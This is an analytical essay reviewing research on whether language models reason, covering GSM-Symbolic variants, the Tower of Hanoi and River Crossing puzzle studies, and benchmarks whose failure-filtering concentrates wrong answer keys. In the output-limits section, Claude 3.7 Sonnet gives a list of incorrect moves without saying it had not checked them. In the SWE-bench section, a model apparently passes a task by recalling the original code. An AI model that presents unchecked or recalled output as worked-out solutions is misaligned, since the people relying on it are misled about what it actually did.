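The blog post also tested whether chance could explain so many declines. The 25 models are not all independent evidence, because many are versions of each other, so the post picked one model from each of seven families. It then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and calculates how often random signs would give a result at least as lopsided. Seven scores can rise or fall in 128 patterns. With the latest and largest tuned model from each family, only 3 of the 128 patterns would lean at least as far towards decline (p = 0.023). With the smallest models, 5 would (p = 0.039).

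This is modest evidence of a general decline, but the seven results are not fully independent because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be a little easier than their variants, even unrelated models will all decline together. The test therefore supports the claim that the variants were harder for these models, but it can't show why.

Długosz and colleagues had answers to individual questions, which allowed a better test. Of their 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and 8 of these declines were significant at the 5% level. After a correction for running 20 tests, only the decline of phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 60% to 39.7% remained significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the decline is "strikingly less prevalent" than the original study implied.

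That conclusion goes too far, because a test on 100 originals will miss many real declines. Suppose all 20 models truly lose 5 points on the variants, and each comparison has a standard error of about 3 points, which is typical for these data. A measured decline must then reach about 6 points to be significant, so the analyst will detect a decline in 39% of the models, or about 8 out of 20. The actual average decline was 5.3 points, so 8 in 20 is what we would expect if every model had declined by a similar amount, and it gives little reason to think the other 12 were unaffected.

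### The larger numbers in the variants

If the variants were harder, it may be because their larger numbers made the arithmetic harder. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the template could not produce the original question, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all. A small model from Mistral set up the right sum but got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted in the wrong order, got −80, and responded that the question contained an error.

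Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it, since most answers in the variants have fewer than five digits and good models handle such numbers almost perfectly. But even rare errors add up over several steps. They checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over four steps, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, compared with the model's reported decline of 8. The blog post estimated that the larger numbers in the toy template alone would lower the score by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.8 points for Llama3-8b-instruct.

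Długosz and colleagues confirmed that, across the whole test, the variants tend to have larger numbers than the originals. They then scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so the score rises by 1 for every extra digit. The original toy question scores 5.1, and the variant with 238 toys scores 7.4. They added this score to the statistical model, so b now compares originals and variants with numbers of similar size. The table shows the eight models that had significant declines.

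| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| gemma-2b | 19 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
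| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

In four of the eight models the decline is no longer significant, and Długosz and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger numbers. The odds ratios support a weaker claim. On the log scale, the correction removes about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini but only about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. These last two lose significance largely because their results were already close to the threshold.

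In a more direct test, Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short program for each question and had a computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2's large decline disappeared, with scores of 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. In one of the two program formats, none of the eight models declined significantly. In the other, only Phi-3.5-mini did, with a p-value just under 0.05. Phi-2's earlier decline, the only one that remained significant after every statistical correction, therefore probably came from errors in calculation rather than in choosing the operations.

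Two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, fit the original hypothesis better. Their scores fell only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that these models reproduce patterns from their training data. But even if a model has memorised some of the original questions, this mainly shows that its score on the originals is too high. Its score on the new variants measures its ability better, and Mathstral still solved 75% of them.

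Arithmetic errors can explain only a little of the decline on longer questions, though the blog post suggested they could contribute. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses to the questions, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, although 97.1% of the equations it wrote were still correct. At that rate, a question would need about 30 steps for arithmetic errors alone to lower the score that far. These models were much worse at planning long solutions than short ones, which is a real limitation, though people also find longer problems harder.

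The blog post had a stronger argument about the spread of scores, which also grew on the longer questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that pattern-matching was getting harder. But the variance of a score depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This is largest at 50%, so scores will vary more as accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%, whatever causes the fall. This may not fully explain the spread, because Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the longest questions had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and 100 independent answers can give no more than 5.

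### Irrelevant clauses

The largest declines came from questions with an added clause that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, Phi-3-mini's score fell from 85% on the original questions to 18%, GPT-4o's from 95% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, from 96% to 77.4%.

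Długosz and colleagues left these questions out of their reanalysis. The blog post did test them, and all 25 models did significantly worse. Models that otherwise score above 80% dropped by 19 to 67 points, which is far too much to be sampling error. The imagined solver that only makes calculation slips would not show this decline. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the clause didn't help much, although a few weaker models improved.

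In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) ruled out, for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the objection that any extra sentence with a number in it might confuse the model. They wrote a new set of irrelevant-clause questions because Mirzadeh and colleagues never released theirs. They also wrote a control version of each question, in which a neutral description of the same length contains the same numbers. They then studied 346 pairs in which the model solved the control but failed the version with the distracting clause.

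Language models process text in a series of layers, and this one has 80. Qu and Gomes copied the model's internal state for the control question into its processing of the distracting one. Doing this in the first 22 layers restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that the model selects which operations to perform in the layers between. Qu and Gomes also doubled the output of 134 components in those layers that counteract the distracting clause, and the model then solved 51% of the questions it had failed. Doubling the output of randomly chosen components elsewhere led it to solve 19%. The errors evidently came from selecting the wrong operations, rather than from misreading the story or getting the arithmetic wrong.

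Whether this plan was unreasonable depends on the norm. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader may suppose that small kiwis don't count. That doesn't excuse the errors in some of the published examples. In one, the task is to work out what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given their prices "now" and the fact that they were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview used last year's prices. Other clauses are more ambiguous, and Qu and Gomes deliberately chose ones plausible enough to distract.

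A rerun in March 2026 tried to separate the two. It tested the 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 (then a frontier model), and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 questions with newly written clauses. The 2024 result replicated on the full set. But another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on those the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, within sampling error.

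This suggests that much of the 2024 decline came from ambiguous questions, but the filter may have introduced a selection effect. If an AI model picks the clauses that are clearly irrelevant, it will tend to pick the ones that AI models find easy to ignore. It rejected, for example, a remark that some goods had sold at a different price last month, which a careful reader would probably disregard. A second AI judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the declines were still within sampling error, so the result does not depend on one judge. Human judges who had not seen the models' answers would make the result more convincing.

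### What later models can and cannot settle

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The 2024 paper's finding about reasoning could still be correct, because it concerned particular models, and a proof by later models with different training isn't evidence of how Phi-3.5-mini solved word problems.

In 2024, the researchers inferred from lower scores on the variants that the models were not reasoning. This inference was weak at the time because sampling error, larger numbers and memorised originals could all have produced the same decline, and it would be just as weak if models had not improved since. The irrelevant clauses were better evidence, but a closer look at the questions themselves counts against them. GPT-4o's result is therefore the informative one in the rerun, because GPT-4o is one of the models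 the original claim was about.

The success of later models counts against the paper's more general claims. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that their results "suggest that scaling training data will not be helpful" for reasoning, and that the problems went too deep for fine-tuning to fix easily. These are predictions about the effects of further training, so later results can refute them. New proofs are better evidence against them than high scores on GSM-Symbolic, whose variants have been public since 2024 and may now be in the training data.

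## Puzzle experiments and the apparent collapse of reasoning

Several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic next moved from school mathematics to puzzles, which an experimenter can make larger without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

The experiments used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there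 too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. A program checked the moves and counted any answer with an illegal move as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with eight or more. The other reasoning models' accuracy also fell to zero beyond some size. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they wrote less, even though they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

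Critics replied with three objections that need separate answers: some of the puzzles had no solution, the scoring made a small error rate look like a collapse, and the answers were too long for the models to write.

### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. Because the first version listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author, RCR Wireless presented the paper in *Anthropic fires back* as the company's own answer to Apple, where Shojaee and colleagues worked. RCR Wireless had to issue a correction.

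That version also made a serious error by assuming that a model repeats its whole list of moves at every step, which would make the length of its output grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, a model would run out of tokens after six or seven disks, almost exactly where the failures began. In practice the models write the list once, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Lawsen corrected this error and a mix-up between five and ten tokens per move. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out a false claim about the mathematical difficulty of Blocks World.

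Lawsen later wrote that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), and The Decoder reported that he considered it a joke filled with errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, emphasized this and argued in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the original result was still basically correct. But the comment's origin is no reason to reject everything in it, and Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response to two of the critics' points.

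### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Shojaee and colleagues gave two or three pairs a boat for two people and larger groups a boat for three. At most five pairs can cross with a boat for three, but the first version of the experiment included groups of six pairs and more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people can carry n pairs across if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1.

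A faultless solver would also score zero on these items, so the result of a null simulation is known without running one. Lawsen wrote that models received zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he gave no example of a model that did so. Shojaee and colleagues also discarded replies that did not follow the requested format, so they may have dropped some plain refusals instead of marking them wrong. The criticism holds either way, because no reply could have scored above zero.

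In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that most models already fail with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically goes wrong at about the fourth crossing. This reply is sound as far as it goes, because the three-pair puzzle has a solution and the solution is short.

The failure is less general than they suggest, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases, with ten runs each, and it had little trouble with any puzzle that used a boat for two. With a boat for four, it reliably took even 100 pairs across. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and so on until everyone is over. Nobody is ever apart from his or her own agent, and the whole routine takes 197 crossings. The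 model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. (The paper's own discussion later treats more than five pairs with a boat for three as solvable, the very mistake it had set out to correct.)

The wording of the puzzle also matters. Chan found that models did much better with three pairs when he called the puzzle by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their working had not reached it, which suggests that they had memorised it. This supports Shojaee and colleagues' suspicion that some apparent reasoning is recall. Shojaee and colleagues based their own result for three pairs on a single item in a single wording, repeated 25 times.

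### Small errors in long answers

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of its earlier moves. It then gets all T moves right with probability pᵀ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives the following success rates.

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
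| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. Accuracy therefore seems to collapse when plotted against the number of disks, though the model is no worse at any single move.

The same scoring effect had already caused a dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 59%. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic questions, the improvement looked gradual.

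A constant error rate also explains why models sometimes made their first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got through more than 100 moves with ten. Shojaee and colleagues found this inconsistent, arguing that a solver that follows an algorithm should not fail earlier on the larger puzzle. But if each move is correct with probability p = 0.99, the chance of a mistake in the first 50 moves is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the chance of 100 correct moves is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, regardless of the number of disks. In a single run of each puzzle, the 12-disk run would fail first almost half the time. Chance is a weaker explanation if the figures are averages over 25 runs. Each average would then have a standard error of about 20 moves, and a gap of 50 moves would be about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference between them.

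The fall in DeepSeek-R1's scores also fits a constant error rate. This Chinese reasoning model solved the puzzle in 18.2% of its runs with eight disks and in none with nine. An error rate that gives 18.2% success with eight disks would give about 3% with nine, and at that success rate all 25 runs would fail about 40% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the random choice of words is not the main cause. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token, and it failed from eight disks onwards instead of nine. This doesn't refute the criticism, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness, and one mistake is still enough to fail. The model also gives practically the same answer every time at temperature zero, so 25 runs contain little more information than one. A model that succeeds in 18% of its random runs may well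 fail at temperature zero.

Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, this result supports the charge. Chan notes that the models already knew the algorithm and had trouble only carrying it out for hundreds of moves, so a reminder would not lower their error rate. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the test with Checker Jumping, whose algorithm models are less likely to know. But the procedure they supplied searches for a solution by trying possible moves and backtracking from dead ends. Carrying out this search by hand can take far more steps than the solution itself, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow a simple procedure.

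Occasional slips that compound over many moves cannot explain the failures on River Crossing. To solve fewer than 4% of puzzles with 11 moves, a model with a constant error rate would have to get more than a quarter of its moves wrong. These failures must therefore have another cause, such as difficulty in finding a plan.

Even on the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate is probably not constant. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. If p were constant at 0.99, the first mistake in failed runs would come on average at about move 79 with eight disks and move 100 with ten.

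Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly on long repetitive tasks. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier text, accumulate over the length of a task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

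accuracy = 1 − exp[−1/(rc²)]

If we fit both formulas to DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate with eight disks, the constant-error-rate formula predicts 81% with five disks and 66% with six, while Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts nearly 100% and 96%. The second pattern looks more like what Shojaee and colleagues saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost perfect with five disks. In about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks and three models, Raju and Netrapalli's formula usually fitted well, though it failed completely in one case.

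A sudden fall in accuracy to zero on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore no evidence that a model stops reasoning at some puzzle size. It is still unclear how much of the fall comes from the scoring alone and how much from a rising error rate on larger puzzles.

### Output limits

At ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, puzzles with 13 or more disks were as impossible as the River Crossing puzzles with six pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed both. But the limit cannot explain where the collapse begins, because there were already failures with eight disks, where the first mistake came about a fifth of the way through the solution.

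A weaker version is that models stop early by choice. When Chan repeated the experiment with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed incorrect moves without working through them. This would explain why the working became shorter on large puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamental limit. Chan calls the behaviour "evidence of good judgment", which is generous, since a model with good judgment would have declined to give a list or said that it had not checked it. He also saw this only from nine disks upwards, and accuracy had already collapsed at eight.

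Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether answer length explained the failures by dividing the Tower of Hanoi into stages. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle. The researchers attribute the failures to the puzzle's complexity, but their test can't separate this from errors compounding over many moves, because eight disks take 255 moves and the model had to get all of them right.

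In another of their experiments, two copies of the model took turns, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks, a puzzle that takes 15 moves. In most runs the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without making progress. Neither occasional slips nor an output limit explains this failure.

Lawsen avoided long answers by asking several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues fairly object that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. A correct program shows that a model can state the method, which few people doubted, but it is little evidence that the model can carry out the steps itself.

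The remaining disagreement is about what standard to hold the models to. Chan writes that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would use a program instead. Marcus argues that failure with eight disks casts serious doubt on whether language models alone could ever reach human-level general intelligence. The experiment supports a narrower claim than either side's main one, which is that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a procedure of several hundred steps in text. This weakness matters to anyone who needs such a procedure done without tools, but it doesn't show that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

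### Newer models

The pattern persists in later models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which are stronger than those in the Apple study but older than the leading models of late 2026. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size.

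Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that a system that truly follows an algorithm would decline gradually. But they also give the formula pᵀ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A system that follows the right algorithm but makes rare slips would therefore fail their test.

A better test would start the model from positions in the middle of a game and mark each move separately. *LEAD* (2026) partly does this, with prompts that give the model an intermediate position and say that it need not solve the whole puzzle. If the share of correct moves is the same with five disks as with 12, the collapse comes from the marking. If the share falls as disks are added, the larger puzzles are harder for the model at every step.

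## Test sets chosen because models fail them

A faultless model scores zero on a test question whose reference answer is wrong, just as it does on a puzzle with no solution. Such questions are a minority in most tests. But test-makers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, because questions that every model can answer no longer show which model is better. This selects for faulty questions as well as hard ones.

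### How a filter collects wrong keys

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) have a wrong key and the other 950 are sound. Every model fails the 50, since a correct answer does not match the key. Three models of different ability would have these failures:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Failures on sound questions | Failures from wrong keys | Share of failures from wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
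| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

An analyst who reads through the best model's failures to learn how it reasons would mostly be reading mistakes by the people who wrote the test. In general, if a share w of the keys is wrong and the model gets a share a of the sound questions right, the share of its recorded failures that comes from the keys is

w ÷ [w + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

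This share approaches 1 as the model's accuracy a approaches 1, however small the fraction w of wrong keys is. If only 1% of the keys were wrong, the share would be 9% for the model with 90% accuracy and 50% for the one with 99%.

The calculation assumes that the model never matches a wrong answer in the key, and that the grader marks the sound questions correctly. A model that makes the same mistake as the question's writer, or that was trained on the key, will pass some faulty questions, which lowers the share of failures that come from faulty questions. Ambiguous questions and graders that reject correct answers add failures that are not the model's fault.

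Filtering with several models makes the problem worse. If two models each miss 10% of the 950 sound questions independently, both will miss only 9 or 10 of them, and wrong keys will again make up 84% of the questions that both fail. In practice, models tend to miss the same questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about financial documents and found that right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs of models. The correlation fell to 0.21 after a provisional automated regrading, so grading errors had caused part of the apparent similarity.

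### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 public expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, and the organisers tried each one on several leading models. They kept a question with a short exact answer only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, which human experts then reviewed and refined. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

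If each attempt was a separate question and 5% of them had wrong answer keys, 3,500 wrong keys would have entered the filter. If all of them had passed, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000. The real figures are unknown, and contributors could revise a question and try again, but the example shows how many wrong keys the reviewers might have had to catch. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The headline figure is an estimate by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, and it includes answers that are merely misleading.

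Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions, all with exact answers that took several steps of reasoning to reach. The answer key was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. They also dropped 11 questions as ill-posed or ambiguous. One of these, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The key used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. The two groups overlapped little, so about a quarter of the 99 questions had some fault.

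### The physics re-grading

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics tests. In four of them, the physicists reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. A question counted as failed after up to five failed attempts in a row for HLE and PHYBench, and after a single failed attempt for the other two. Physics PhD students sorted the 250 failures by cause.

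| Test | Failures reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Some of the faults are obvious. One HLE question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which cannot be negative, but the answer key gives −√2. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed with that answer. PHYBench's grading program compares the written form of two formulas, and it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key has the same quantity written as √6P/18.

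Other cases needed judgment. Two students reviewed 196 of the failures and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, and only 22 were about whether the model was at fault. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would be at fault in at most 34 of the 250 failures, unless both reviewers sometimes made the same mistake. They could have, because they saw a preliminary review by an AI model.

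The figure of 12 in 250, about 5%, understates the share of the model's wrong answers that are its own fault. A model that misses a sound question one time in ten will almost never miss it five times running, but a correct answer is marked wrong every time if the key is wrong. Requiring repeated failure therefore removes most of the model's real mistakes before the audit. In a separate set of runs on HLE's physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol failed about 107 of 202 questions per run, including about 25 of the 116 that remained after the audit. Roughly a quarter of its failures in these runs were therefore on questions that the reviewers did not reject, compared with 8 of 98 in the audit.

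The model's score on these questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit only because 86 questions were removed. The number of answers marked correct fell slightly, from about 96 of 202 to about 91 of 116. The increase is therefore only as reliable as the reviewers' verdicts on the removed questions. For 13 of the HLE questions, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If all 13 were sound and the model had failed every one, its score would still be about 71%. The difference between two groups' fault rates raises a larger doubt. Yeadon and colleagues found faults in about a quarter of their questions, while Ansari and colleagues found them in at least 43% of theirs. The two groups reviewed different selections of questions, but they may also have disagreed about how much a question can omit before it counts as faulty.

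The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a test in condensed matter theory, is stronger because reviewers checked all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on nearly the same set of questions.

On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the official score was 32.3% on 70 questions. Ansari and colleagues could not see the official answers, so their reviewers worked out new ones for 56 of the questions. The model scored 82.6% on these with the original wording. The choice of questions explains little of this rise. Even if all the officially accepted answers were among the 56, the official score on them would have been about 40%. The rest must come from differences in the answers or the grading, but nobody outside the official evaluation can tell which. The reviewers could use AI tools,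 and only one person worked on each question, so some of the new answers may contain a model's mistake. After repairs and two exclusions, the score was 87.5%.

Models still made real errors on corrected tests. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions from the corrected tests that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly in fewer than two of four attempts. On one question, the model found the three numbers it needed (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead in all four attempts. On another, it used the centre of mass to work out where the fragments of an exploding projectile land, although the fragments may land at different times. After correcting the answer keys and dropping the faulty questions, Yeadon and colleagues still found wrong final answers in 83 of 237 solutions by three leading models. Another 24 solutions reached the right answer through a mistaken step.

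### Medical questions that every model missed

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical tests. All twelve missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

Random guessing cannot explain this agreement. If each of the twelve models had picked at random among the wrong options, at least eight would have agreed on about 20 of the 107 questions. But the agreement does not show that the keys are wrong, because many models would also choose the same wrong option if it were tempting, and models trained on similar text may share a mistake.

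The questions themselves give more direct evidence. Some have garbled options, such as "All buccal cusp are fo same size". One asks whether an index of daily functioning "*alone*" is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), but for only 60 of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%). No clinician reviewed these verdicts, so 61% is not a reliable error rate. The gap between the two rates is consistent with the idea that questions every model fails are more likely to be faulty, but an AI checker might also be more likely to doubt a key when it would have made the same mistake as the twelve models.

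Faulty questions of this kind matter much less for comparisons between models. Questions that every model misses lower all the scores equally, and removing the 125 doubtful questions left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged. The faulty questions would matter a great deal if a test-maker published the 107 questions as a new, harder medical exam.

### Programming tasks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model is given a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

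OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned and a correct solution did not need.

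The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The audit did not cover 362 of the tasks in the full set.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. A faulty key can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, because a model that remembers the original code can look more capable than one that solves the problem as described.

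### The disadvantage of having served as the filter

Even if the answer key is entirely correct, a filtered test is unfair to the models used to filter it. If such a model missed the selected questions by chance, its score will return to its usual level on a second run, an example of regression to the mean. But if it missed them because of lasting gaps in its knowledge, it will score zero again, while an equally able model without those gaps will do as well as usual. A second run therefore removes only the part of the disadvantage that comes from chance.

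HLE's organisers acknowledge that low scores are partly by design. They attribute scores above zero to models guessing inconsistently from one run to the next, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Scale AI lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 among the models used to filter the questions. These four scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, while the later GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Some of that gap may come from the filter, but GPT-5 is also a better model, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two causes. DeepSeek-R1, which is not on the list, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, close to o1's 8.0% on the full exam. This suggests that the filter puts a listed model at only a small disadvantage to an unlisted one that tends to miss the same questions.

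The computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned in 2022, when most complaints were about hype, that language technology researchers risked understating what their systems could do. Readers can make the same mistake if they take a low score on a filtered test as a measure of the model's ability in the whole subject.

A correction can favour a model in the same way. In four of their tests, Ansari and colleagues removed faulty questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them. A faulty question that GPT-5.6-Sol passed stayed in the test, even if another model lost a mark on it. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score of the three main models on two of these tests before the correction and on all four after it. The new lead may be genuine, but the method contributed to it.

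### Auditing passes as well as failures

An audit that examines only failures can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a grader passes 800 of 1,000 answers and fails 200, and that 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures are grading mistakes. The score of 80% is correct because the mistakes cancel out, but an auditor who checks only the failures will raise it to 85%.

This happens on a small scale in *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026), a study of 15 models on statistics exams. They reviewed a question's answer key only if at most one model had matched it, and they corrected two errors. This method could not detect a wrong key that two or more models had matched.

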